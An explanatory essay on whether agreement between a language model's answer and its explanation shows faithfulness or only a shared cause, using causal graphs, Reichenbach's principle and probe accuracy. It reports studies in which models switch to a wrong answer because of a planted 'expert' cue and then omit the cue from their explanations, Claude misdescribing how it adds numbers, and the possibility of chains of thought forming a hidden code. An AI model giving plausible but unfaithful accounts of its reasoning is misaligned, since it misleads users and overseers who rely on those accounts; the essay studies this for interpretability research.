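# Does agreement between a model's answer and its explanation show faithfulness or only a shared cause?

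## What is agreement between an answer and an explanation, and what would make the explanation faithful?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question and explain the answer. The answer may be an option letter, a number or a verdict, and the explanation is text that gives reasons for it. The two nearly always agree, and people rely on that agreement. A developer looking for a bug or a doctor weighing a suggested diagnosis reads the explanation to learn how the model reached its answer. But the model generates the explanation too, and it can fit the answer perfectly while having little to do with what produced the answer.

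### Text from left to right

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Each token can therefore depend only on the tokens before it.

So it matters which comes first. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders as formulas. Let $x$ be the prompt, $A$ the answer and $E$ the explanation, and read $\sim$ as "drawn from". A post-hoc explanation follows the answer:

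$$A \sim p(A \mid x), \qquad E \sim p(E \mid x, A).$$

A chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer, reverses this:

$$E \sim p(E \mid x), \qquad A \sim p(A \mid x, E).$$

A post-hoc explanation cannot have caused the answer, because the model writes it after the answer. A chain of thought comes first and so could have caused the answer, but the formula does not guarantee that it did. The model still has access to the prompt $x$ and may answer from that without using $E$.

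The phrase "the model's explanation" is ambiguous for reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, because one run usually produces a reasoning trace and then a shorter reply for the user. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in questions put to 12 such models. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the replies.

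The left-to-right rule also applies only to the text. Inside the model, computation about later words can happen before those words are written. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of asking Claude what you call someone who studies the stars. Claude replies "An astronomer", and to choose "An" over "A" it must already be planning a word that starts with a vowel. If a model can plan one word ahead, it might also plan a paragraph ahead, with an internal state, called an answer commitment ($C$), that favours one option before the chain of thought begins. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has asked whether Claude's written steps are the ones it took or a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached.

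### An expert, a planet and a wrong answer

Suppose a model is asked which planet has the hottest surface, with the options (A) Mars, (B) Mercury, (C) Jupiter and (D) Venus. The model correctly answers D. Someone then adds "An expert chose option B" to the prompt, and the model switches to B. It explains that Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun and so gets the most sunlight. This is true and is a reason to choose B, but the model doesn't mention the expert.

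A planted sentence of this kind is called a cue. Adding the cue, with everything else kept the same, changes the answer, so the cue is a deciding factor ($R$), meaning a feature of the input or of the model's processing that in fact changed the answer.

The planet question is made up, but Eftekharizadeh (2026) ran nearly the same experiment in *What Would Falsify It?*. The cue was a sentence added to 2,116 reasoning questions, saying that a domain expert had looked at the question and chosen option X, which was always wrong. It raised the rate of answering X by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B. The prompt then continued "Why did you choose (X)? Because", and the model completed the sentence. The completions attributed the answer to the expert in 1.75%, 0.43% and 6.43% of items respectively. The completions were at most 48 tokens long, and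 the detector used to count mentions of the expert may have missed some. A much wider search through all 8,464 explanations in the study found eight more, most of them cut off by the length limit. These models are small, so the effect may not be the same size in larger ones.

Larger models also follow experts. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, added the sentence "A subject expert chose option X" to questions in five languages. Across four models, 41.1% of the answers that were right without the sentence switched to the wrong option it named. The rate ranged from 17.0% for GPT-5.4 to 66.0% for Gemma-4-31B. They asked the models only for a letter, so their result applies to the answer in the planet example, not the explanation.

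### Faithful, plausible, correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. The Mercury explanation is plausible, at least to someone who doesn't consider Venus, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out what changed the answer from D to B.

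Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation and takes it for the model's actual reasons. They conclude that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation looks, because people cannot see the model's decision process and would not need the explanation if they could.

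An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, as their thought experiment shows. Imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. When the answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would misreport the basis of every answer.

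Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. As Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a model can get an answer wrong and explain faithfully how it did so. Suppose a different model is given no cue, ranks the planets by distance from the Sun, wrongly answers Mercury, and gives that ranking as its explanation. That explanation is faithful. Now suppose a model that would otherwise have answered Mercury is told that an expert chose D, switches to Venus, and explains that a thick atmosphere traps heat. The answer and the physics are right, but the explanation is unfaithful because it omits the expert's choice. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg keep answer keys out of the evaluation. The distinction also matters in practice. Young notes that about 6.7% of the official answers in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, are wrong, which distorts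 a model's accuracy score but has no bearing on whether it acknowledged a hint.

Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the deciding factor was a good reason. Following an expert is often sensible, and Ravikiran and Vohra avoid calling it irrational. When they described the source as correct 20% of the time, Gemma abandoned a right answer in 1.3% of cases. When they described it as correct 90% of the time, Gemma did so in 58.6% of cases. This looks much like weighing testimony, and an explanation that said "I went with the expert" would have been both reasonable and faithful.

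Any explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect some mismatch on some inputs and want faithfulness measured by degree instead of as pass or fail. Later work has turned the definition into checkable rules. According to *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), an explanation should mention an inserted factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. The "only if" is needed because, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, a model could copy its whole input as the explanation. Nothing would be omitted, but the reader wouldn't learn which parts affected the decision.

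*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a different standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The Mercury explanation fails both standards. It omits a factor that changed the decision, and a reader who believed it would expect the model to stay with Mercury after someone deleted the expert, but the model goes back to Venus.

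### Reporting the decision and taking part in it

Siegel and colleagues name two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision process. Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the explanation, which is possible only if the explanation is written before the answer.

A post-hoc "I chose B because the expert did" can therefore be faithful in the explanatory sense but cannot be faithful in the causal one. An answer can also depend on an explanation that leaves out what influenced it. Suppose the model first writes its sentence about Mercury and the Sun as a chain of thought, then answers B. When an experimenter replaces the sentence with one about the atmosphere of Venus, the model answers D, so the answer depends on the text. But the expert's choice had influenced the model to write about Mercury, and a reader could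 not learn that from the chain of thought.

Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring the properties separately. Capable models can solve many tasks without writing anything down, so their answers on those tasks may not depend on the text, even if the text is accurate. A model might also use words differently from people, either because the meanings have drifted or because the words form a hidden code. Its answer would then depend on the text, but anyone who read the text as ordinary English would be misled.

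### What "consistent" can mean

Researchers use "consistency" for several relations between an answer and an explanation, and one can hold without the others. The loosest is support, where the explanation gives a reason for this answer and not for a rival. For example, closeness to the Sun supports the answer "Mercury." A reader can check for support without knowing anything about the model, so support alone doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

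A stricter relation is recoverability, where someone who sees only the explanation can work out the answer. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained a model to do this for commonsense questions with three options. Given the options and the explanation but not the question, it found the right option 84.8% of the time from explanations written by people and 62.0% of the time from explanations by a model trained to answer and explain together. Its target was the official answer rather than the explaining model's own answer, so this measures recoverability only indirectly. When it also saw the question, its accuracy with the human explanations rose to 90.4%. Recoverability can be low just because an explanation is brief, since people write explanations to be read with the question. For example, "Usually a hamburger with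 friends indicates a good time" is a fine reason for "have fun" if the reader knows what was asked. High recoverability is also easy to achieve, because any explanation that ends "so the answer is B" has it.

If an explanation describes a procedure, one can check whether following it gives the answer. For explanations that are themselves small models, such as decision trees or lists of rules, Jacovi and Goldberg use the term fidelity for how often the explanation, when run, reproduces the original model's decisions. What a match shows depends heavily on when the procedure is run. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates the question into a program and the answer is whatever the program returns. The procedure then produces the answer, although a cue could still have influenced how the model wrote the program. If somebody runs the procedure afterwards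 as a check, a match shows only that it would have given the same answer. For example, "Pick the planet nearest the Sun" always returns Mercury, but it did not cause the switch to B.

The remaining relation is whether the same parts of the prompt mattered for the answer and for the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, measure this with Shapley values. They hide random subsets of the input tokens, record how the output probabilities shift, and credit each token with its average contribution. They do this once for the answer and once for the explanation, then compare the two sets of contributions. In their toy example, the prompt is "3! equals what?" and the model says 6. If "3" mattered most for the answer and "!" mattered most for the explanation, the two sets do not match.

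This last comparison is the only one that might catch the Mercury explanation, which supports B, reveals B to a reader and leads to B when followed. The profiles will differ if the expert sentence strongly affects the answer but barely affects the explanation. They may not differ, however, because, as Eftekharizadeh stresses, a cue can influence an explanation that never mentions it, and from the outside this looks the same as no influence. Parcalabescu and Frank go further and hold that all the usual tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues dispute that description of their own test.

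### Causes, drawn as arrows

Agreement is a correlation, and a correlation can arise in more than one way. Ice-cream sales and burglaries both rise in summer, though neither causes the other. A causal graph shows this with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Temperature has arrows to both ice-cream sales and burglaries, so it is their common cause, or shared cause. If nothing else connects them, ice-cream sales carry no information about burglaries on days with the same temperature. Statisticians then say that temperature screens off one from the other.

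A mediator is a variable that passes an effect from one variable to another. Suppose the model answers B because of the expert cue, then writes a reason based on that answer. The graph is cue → $A$ → $E$, and the answer is the mediator. If the cue instead changes the chain of thought, which then determines the answer, the graph is cue → $E$ → $A$, and the explanation is the mediator. The cue may also produce a commitment to an answer, $C$, before the model writes the answer or the explanation. The commitment then shapes both, with one arrow from $C$ to $E$ and another from $C$ to $A$. In all three cases, the user sees "B" beside a sentence about Mercury and the Sun.

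To learn which arrows exist, one can intervene: set a variable from outside and watch what follows. The notation is $do(\ldots)$. Closing every ice-cream stand in town is $do(\text{sales} = 0)$, and if temperature was the whole story, the burglaries continue. Planting a cue is an intervention on the prompt, and its effect on the answer is a difference:

$$P(A = \mathrm{B} \mid do(\text{cue})) - P(A = \mathrm{B} \mid do(\text{no cue})).$$

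The second term is needed because models can choose the cued answer without the cue. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, they chose the wrong option in question about 22% of the time when the prompt included no expert, so counting every match between answer and cue would have attributed to the expert some errors the models would have made anyway. The experimenter who replaced the sentence about Mercury with one about Venus also intervened, but on the explanation. The prompt, including the expert, stayed the same, so only an arrow from $E$ to $A$ could account for the answer's change to D.

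## Which causal arrangements produce the same agreement, and can observation tell them apart?

Most readers never intervene on the model. They only see that its answers and explanations agree, which rules out far fewer causal arrangements than they might expect.

### The arrangements

| Arrangement | Graph | In the planet question |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation causes the answer | $E \rightarrow A$ | The model writes that Mercury is closest to the Sun, and this text leads it to B. |
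| The answer causes the explanation | $A \rightarrow E$ | The model picks B, then writes a reason that fits B. |
| A commitment causes both | $E \leftarrow C \rightarrow A$ | An internal state already favours B. It leads to the sentence about Mercury and, separately, to the letter B. |
| A deciding factor causes both | $E \leftarrow R \rightarrow A$ | The model has worked out internally that Mercury is nearest the Sun. That result leads to the sentence and, separately, to the letter. |
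| Mixture | several of these arrows | The commitment favours B, and the sentence about Mercury then makes B more likely still. |

The order of the text always rules out one of the first two arrangements. But a shared cause comes before both pieces of text, so it remains possible in either order.

A deciding factor can lead to a commitment, but the two are different. A commitment favours an option and need not contain any reason for it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls the favoured option the "pre-committed answer". The expert's choice, which is a deciding factor, might produce a commitment to B, which then produces both the letter and the sentence. Both kinds of shared cause would then be present in one reply.

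Engineers can build the deciding-factor arrangement on purpose. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) describes a system that names the emotion on a face and explains its answer. Both the answer and the explanation depend on a set of internal numbers that record which facial movements are present. Training pushes the system to change both when a relevant movement is set to zero, and neither when an irrelevant one is.

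The arrangement can also arise unintentionally. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) trained models on artificial examples, each with a hidden state, a written rationale and a final claim. The model with ordinary training learned to produce the right claim every time, but its internal representation of the rationale did not carry the information needed to pick that claim. The paper concludes that the model had stopped using the rationale. A reader would still have seen a rationale followed by the matching claim.

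Agreement can arise even when neither the answer nor the explanation causes the other and they share no cause, if the pairs we see have been selected for agreement. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, give an example of how selection creates a correlation. A university admits students for ability or for their parents' donations. Ability and wealth may be unrelated in the population, but they are negatively correlated among admitted students, because students with neither didn't get in. Similarly, if a model's answers and explanations each favoured one of two options independently and at random, and a service discarded 78% of the mismatched pairs before anyone saw them, about 82% of the remaining pairs would match.

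### Mixtures are common

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tried to find out which causal arrangements real models have. They tested four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2) on six arithmetic and logic tasks. For each of the 24 combinations, they changed the chain of thought while keeping the instructions constant, then did the reverse, and checked whether the model's accuracy changed. Both changes affected accuracy in 10 combinations, only the change to the chain of thought did in 4, only the change to the instructions did in 5, and neither did in 5.

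They call the pattern in which only the instructions matter "common cause", by which they mean the instruction, not an internal commitment. The "neither" group might also contain shared causes. The question stayed the same throughout, so it could have led separately to the chain of thought and the answer without either test detecting it.

Bao and colleagues go too far when they regard the pattern in which only the chain of thought affects the answer as real reasoning that tends to give faithful explanations. In one of their tests of the instructions, they planted a sentence such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer, but kept the chain of thought fixed. This test would not detect a cue that works by changing what the model writes in its chain of thought, as the expert's choice did in the version of the planet example where the model wrote about Mercury first.

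The classification is also somewhat fragile. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, applied the same scheme to GPT-4 with fewer kinds of edit, and two of the six tasks changed category. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the earlier study found that only one of the two possible causes, the chain of thought, affected the answer, while the later study found that neither did. The categories depend on a significance test, so a weak effect can be counted as no effect. Fu and colleagues think a language model's behaviour is most likely "a mixture of reasoning and explaining". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was closer to a pure chain, since only the written steps affected its answers in five of six tasks.

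One might be able to infer the arrangement without edits, from how often the chain of thought and the answer fail to match. Mismatches should be rare if the answer comes from the text, but can be more common if both come from a shared cause, since each can then go wrong separately. Bao and colleagues found some support for this. On addition, where only the instructions mattered, the rates of mismatches, such as a wrong calculation followed by a right answer, were 65% for GPT-3.5 and 74% for GPT-4. Where only the chain of thought mattered, the rates ranged from 0 to 18%. But where both mattered, they ranged from 6% to 44%, so a rate of 10% could belong to either of these last two groups. The rate also depends on how noisy each causal link is, and with suitable noise every arrangement can produce the same rate.

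### Reichenbach's principle

In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic account of how correlations arise from causes. In one of his examples, which Hofer-Szabó quotes in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, both lamps in a room suddenly go out. The two bulbs could have burned out at the same moment by chance, but we look for a blown fuse.

Applied to answers and explanations, the principle runs as follows. Take many yes-or-no questions. Let $A$ be the event that the model answers yes, and $E$ the event that its explanation argues for yes. They are positively correlated if they occur together more often than they would if they were independent:

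$$P(A, E) > P(A)\,P(E).$$

According to Reichenbach, there are then three possibilities. $A$ causes $E$, or $E$ causes $A$, or some earlier event $C$ causes both. In the last case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out, $C$ must meet four conditions, where $\neg C$ means that $C$ does not occur:

$$P(A, E \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(E \mid C)$$

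$$P(A, E \mid \neg C) = P(A \mid \neg C)\,P(E \mid \neg C)$$

$$P(A \mid C) > P(A \mid \neg C)$$

$$P(E \mid C) > P(E \mid \neg C)$$

The two equations express screening off: once we know whether $C$ occurred, the explanation gives no further information about the answer. The two inequalities require $C$ to make both the answer and the explanation more likely. Together the four conditions guarantee the correlation, and Hofer-Szabó's proof gives its exact size:

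$$P(A,E) - P(A)P(E) = P(C)\,P(\neg C)\,\big[P(A \mid C) - P(A \mid \neg C)\big]\big[P(E \mid C) - P(E \mid \neg C)\big].$$

Reichenbach's theatre troupe illustrates the formula. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant, and the food is bad on 10% of nights. The encyclopedia assumes that each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The difference, 4.4 percentage points, is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.7$.

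The principle is about frequencies over many cases. If both actors are ill tonight, the chance that the food was bad is about 88%, so even a known common cause may be absent on a given night. A single transcript in which the answer fits the explanation isn't a correlation. A correlation requires many questions, or many runs of one question, across which both the answer and the explanation vary.

The formula also shows why something that never varies cannot be the common cause. If $C$ is always present, $P(\neg C)$ is zero and so is the right-hand side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* makes this point about atoms, which are always present and so cannot produce a correlation in this sense. Training is likewise the same for every question put to one model, so it cannot be what makes the model's answers and explanations vary together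 from question to question, though people sometimes say the two agree because both come from the same training. Training can still determine how strongly a commitment affects the answer and the explanation.

Training varies between models. Suppose one model answers yes 90% of the time and, independently, argues for yes 90% of the time, whatever the question. A second model does each 10% of the time, also independently. Someone who pools equal numbers of transcripts from the two will find a strong correlation between answer and explanation, because both depend on a common cause, which model wrote the transcript.

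### One table, several causes

Let $C$, $A$ and $E$ now be variables that take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose $C$, a commitment, is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The answer matches it with probability 0.9, and so does the explanation, independently of the answer. $A$ and $E$ agree when both match $C$ or both miss it:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

The model's explanation therefore supports its answer 82% of the time, though the explanation has no effect on the answer. Over many questions, the proportions are:

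| | $E = 1$ | $E = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A = 1$ | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| $A = 0$ | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The same table can arise without the commitment. Suppose $E$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the model's answer copies $E$ 82% of the time. The share of questions with $A = 1$ and $E = 1$ is then $0.5 \times 0.82 = 0.41$, and the other three entries also match the earlier table. The table is also identical if the answer comes first and the explanation copies it 82% of the time. The two pooled models above produce the same table too, and the service that discards mismatches matches it to two decimals. Collecting more transcripts would only measure these four numbers more precisely.

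The arrangements come apart when an experimenter sets the explanation by hand. If $E$ causes $A$, then $P(A = 1)$ is 0.82 when the experimenter sets $E$ to 1 and 0.18 when the experimenter sets it to 0, a shift of 0.64. If $C$ causes both, the new explanation leaves $C$ as it was, so $P(A = 1)$ is 0.5 either way and the shift is 0. Setting the answer by hand and watching the explanation separates the remaining pair:

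| Arrangement | Agreement | Shift in $P(A=1)$ when $E$ goes from 0 to 1 by hand | Shift in $P(E=1)$ when $A$ goes from 0 to 1 by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ causes both | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| $E$ causes $A$ | 82% | 0.64 | 0 |
| $A$ causes $E$ | 82% | 0 | 0.64 |
| $C$ causes both on half the questions, $E$ causes $A$ on the rest | 82% | 0.32 | 0 |

The last row shows one possible split between those two arrangements. Any other split gives the same observed table, so 82% agreement is compatible with every shift from 0 to 0.64. Even if we measured a shift of 0.32, we couldn't tell whether half the answers depended heavily on the text or all of them depended on it a little.

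If we assume nothing about the causal arrangement, the range is even wider. The explanation supported 0 on half the questions, and we don't know what the model would have answered on those if the explanation had supported 1. $P(A = 1 \mid do(E = 1))$ is 0.41 if all those answers would have been 0, and 0.91 if all would have been 1. By the same reasoning, $P(A = 1 \mid do(E = 0))$ lies between 0.09 and 0.59. The shift could therefore be anything from $-0.18$ to $0.82$. So 82% agreement is consistent even with a negative shift, which would mean that explanations on balance push the model away from the answer they support.

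Experiments that edit chains of thought show that setting an explanation by hand is difficult. But telling the causal arrangements apart requires some intervention or some knowledge from outside the table.

### Fixing the commitment, and what it leaves open

Observing $C$ as well might help tell the arrangements apart. In the shared-cause case, $A$ and $E$ are independent given $C$. Among questions with $C = 1$, the answer is 1 in 90% of cases whether the explanation argues for 1 or for 0.

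The agreement rate does not fall, however. Among the questions with $C = 1$, the answer and the explanation both equal 1 in 81% of cases and both equal 0 in 1%, so they still agree 82% of the time. Fixing the commitment removes only the agreement beyond what two independent variables, each equal to 1 in 90% of cases, would reach. The unchanged 82% therefore does not show that the explanation matters.

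Suppose the check succeeds, and $A$ and $E$ are independent given $C$. That still doesn't show that $C$ is a shared cause, because $C$ might be a link between the explanation and the answer:

$$E \leftarrow C \rightarrow A \qquad\qquad E \rightarrow C \rightarrow A$$

On the right, the model writes the explanation $E$, which puts the model into a state $C$ that favours an option, and that state produces the answer $A$. If $C$ matches $E$ 90% of the time and $A$ matches $C$ 90% of the time, the joint probabilities of all three variables are the same as under the shared cause. Setting $E$ by hand shifts $P(A = 1)$ by 0.64 on the right and by 0 on the left. Setting $C$ by hand shifts it by 0.8 in both. So if an experimenter changes the internal state and the answer changes, this shows that $C$ affects $A$, but not whether the explanation was involved.

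Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Ambuehl and colleagues explain that Verma and Pearl showed in 1990 that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables, ignoring arrow direction, and have the same places where arrows from two unconnected causes meet at one effect. Both graphs above join $E$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, and no arrows meet in either, so they are equivalent. The graph $A \rightarrow C \rightarrow E$ is also equivalent to them, which matters for post-hoc explanations, where $C$ could be a state that the answer produced.

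Observation alone can identify the arrangement in which the commitment and the explanation each affect the answer but have no connection with each other. The two are then independent overall but dependent among questions with the same answer. If there are no hidden common causes, no other graph of these three variables produces that pattern. But the pattern requires commitments and explanations to be uncorrelated, and in the hard cases the commitment, explanation and answer all point to the same option.

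Knowing the time order of the variables helps more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* states a theorem by Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, under which observed probabilities do identify a single graph. Among other things, the theorem requires that we know which variables come earlier, that no common causes are hidden, and that every combination of values sometimes occurs. Language models meet the requirement about order unusually well, since an internal state at one token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. When researchers probe for a commitment $C$, the position of the reading therefore matters a lot. If they read $C$ at the end of the prompt, before the explanation begins, the explanation cannot have caused it, and $E \rightarrow C \rightarrow A$ is impossible. If they read it after the explanation, $C$ could be a link between the explanation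 and the answer, or an earlier commitment that has persisted.

The requirement that every combination occur is harder to meet. Observation becomes less informative as the explanation and the commitment agree more closely. If the explanation always argues for whatever the commitment favours, there are no questions with $C = 1$ and $E = 0$, so the data can't show which of the two the answer would have followed had they differed.

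A late reading can also screen off the answer from the explanation for trivial reasons. Once the model's probabilities for the answer token are fixed, the answer is independent of everything earlier, under every arrangement in which the explanation comes first. A state can screen off the answer without having influenced the explanation. Suppose the prompt leads to the explanation $E$ by one route and to a state $G$ by another, and $G$ alone produces the answer $A$. Then $G$ screens off $A$ from $E$, but it is not a common cause because it does not cause $E$.

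### When a common cause fails to screen off

Reichenbach's principle has counterexamples, and philosophers disagree about how serious they are. The most famous come from quantum mechanics, where measurements on two distant particles can correlate even though, on very plausible assumptions, no earlier state screens them off. Others resemble situations that arise with language models.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory that makes a chemical by a process that works only 80% of the time, purely by chance. Whenever it works, it also releases a pollutant. Once the process has started, chemical and pollutant appear together with probability 0.8, whereas independence would require $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The start of the process is therefore a common cause that doesn't screen them off. A language model has no hidden chance event of this kind, because its computation is a fixed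 function of the text so far, apart from small numerical variations. Chance enters when the software draws a token. But a draw early in a chain of thought can have the same effect. If the commitment is evenly balanced and the first word happens to be "Mercury", that word may tip both the rest of the explanation and the answer. The commitment then correctly fails to screen off the explanation from the answer, because part of the explanation helped to cause the answer.

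Some correlations have no causal basis because the two events overlap. The encyclopedia entry on Reichenbach's principle gives the example of typing "Lewis", which includes typing "L-e-w" but isn't an effect of it. An explanation that ends "so the answer is B" overlaps with the answer in a similar way, so treating that last clause as agreement counts the answer twice.

Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries, so they correlate without influencing each other. The usual reply is that the common cause principle applies only to independent draws from one stable distribution, and successive years are not such draws. Test questions may not be either. For example, a benchmark might begin with easy questions whose answers are mostly yes and end with hard ones whose answers are mostly no, and a model's answers and explanations could both follow that trend for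 unrelated reasons.

The answer and the explanation may also have more than one common cause. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* describes two commuters who don't know each other. Each tends to skip the 8 a.m. train if it is full or has no dining car. Their choices correlate, and removing the correlation requires knowing both whether the train was full and whether it had a dining car. In the planet question, the expert's choice and the distance from the Sun might both affect the answer and the explanation. If researchers hold only the expert's choice fixed, the answer and the explanation will still correlate, but that won't show that the explanation affected the answer.

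In all these cases, either a common cause fails to screen off the correlation or there is no common cause. The opposite problem is that a suitable common cause is always available on paper. Mathematicians have proved that for any correlation, one can enlarge the set of possible events so that it includes a $C$ with all four of Reichenbach's properties. For example, even if the explanation causes the answer, one can attribute the 82% table to a hidden commitment that both match 90% of the time, or to one that the explanation matches 95% of the time and the answer about 86%. No table of answers and explanations could therefore refute the claim that "they only agree because of a shared cause." The claim becomes testable when someone specifies where in the model the cause is, at which token it appears and what would follow from changing it.

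### Noisy readings

Researchers infer a model's commitment rather than observing it directly. They train a probe, a small program that predicts the commitment from the model's internal activity, and its predictions are sometimes wrong.

Return to the case where $C$ causes both and the explanation has no effect. Suppose a probe reads $C$ correctly 80% of the time, with errors that have nothing to do with the answer or the explanation. Take the questions where it reads 1. In 80% of them $C$ really is 1, and in the other 20% it is 0. The answer is 1 with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and the same goes for the explanation. If the reading screened them off, both would be 1 with probability $0.74 \times 0.74$, or about 0.55. The actual probability is

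$$0.8 \times 0.81 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.65.$$

The gap of 0.10 comes entirely from the probe's mistakes, although it looks like an effect of the explanation on the answer. Without the probe, the gap was $0.41 - 0.25 = 0.16$, so holding the probe's reading fixed removes only about a third of the dependence. In this example, a probe with 90% accuracy still leaves 36% of the dependence, one with 95% leaves 19%, and one with 99% leaves 4%.

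Epidemiologists call this residual confounding. *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking* discusses it in studies of whether vaping leads teenagers to smoke. These studies adjust for other factors that make a person likely to smoke, but measure them imperfectly. The review quotes a warning that error rates "as low as 10%" can defeat the adjustment.

Even a probe that makes no mistakes can also leave some dependence between the answer and the explanation unaccounted for, if its output is too coarse. Suppose half the commitments to 1 are strong, so that the answer and the explanation each match the commitment with probability 0.99, and half are weak, so that each matches with probability 0.7. A probe that reports only "1" doesn't distinguish strong commitments from weak ones. When it reports "1", the answer and the explanation are both 1 with probability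 0.735, compared with 0.714 if they were independent. This small difference would be statistically significant with enough questions.

If researchers know a probe's error rate, they can calculate how much dependence would remain under a pure shared cause and check whether the observed dependence is larger. In the 80% example, they should expect a gap of 0.10 if the explanation has no effect, and a clearly larger gap would point to something beyond the shared cause. But the error rate is hard to find because researchers can't observe the commitment directly to check the probe against it.

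Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proved in 1976 that if a two-valued common cause screens off two events from each other, it must correlate with each of them more strongly than they correlate with each other. This provides another check on a proposed common cause. In the 82% example, the commitment matches the answer 90% of the time. A candidate that matched the answer only 80% of the time could not account for the agreement by itself, if yes and no remained equally common. But the check applies to the commitment, not to the probe's reading of it. The probe with 80% accuracy matches the answer 74% of the time, less than the explanation's 82%, although the commitment produces all of the correlation in that example. When a probe predicts the answer less well than the explanation does, the explanation may contribute something of its own, or the probe may just be poor.

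## Can a shared cause itself make an explanation faithful?

A post-hoc explanation cannot have caused its answer, so it can report the real reason only by drawing on the answer or on something earlier that also led to the answer. The answer is a poor source, because the model would answer "B" whether it followed the expert or reasoned that Mercury is nearest the Sun. At best, then, a post-hoc explanation shares a cause with its answer, and whether that makes it faithful depends on what the cause is.

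An earthquake that knocks down a building also moves the needle of a seismograph. The needle did nothing to the building, but its trace is a good record of what did. Suppose a surveyor later sees the rubble and writes "earthquake" because earthquakes cause most building collapses in that town. She may well be right. But she would have written the same thing if rotten beams had left the same rubble, whereas the seismograph would have recorded no earthquake.

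### What an answer and an explanation can share

One possible shared cause is a commitment to an answer. The expert's choice could commit the model to B, but so could a mistaken belief about planets. If the explanation is based only on that commitment, it will give reasons for B in both cases, and the reader can't tell how the model came to favour B. An explanation that describes the commitment instead of giving reasons for B, such as "I had settled on Mercury before considering the other planets", could still be faithful.

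Measures that reward any overlap in causes could give an unfaithful explanation a high score. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) uses activation patching, in which researchers copy internal activity from one run of a model into another and observe how the output changes. They do this for many layers and parts of the input, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and score faithfulness by how similar the two patterns of effects are. If one commitment produced both the answer and the explanation, the two patterns could be similar even if the explanation misstated the reason for the answer.

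Another possible shared cause is general knowledge of what usually justifies such an answer. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, from Anthropic, gives a clear case in its account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. The first path produces something near 92, the second determines that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and the two results combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

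The sum is right, and anyone who follows the steps in the explanation will get 95. But the researchers did not find the model carrying a 1. The explanation correctly describes the model combining the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, but misdescribes how it gets the rest. The researchers could have missed a carrying step, because their tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

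Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because Claude learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but has to develop its own internal methods for doing sums. If so, Claude would probably describe carrying even if it had looked up 95 in a memorised table, though nobody tested this by changing the method it used.

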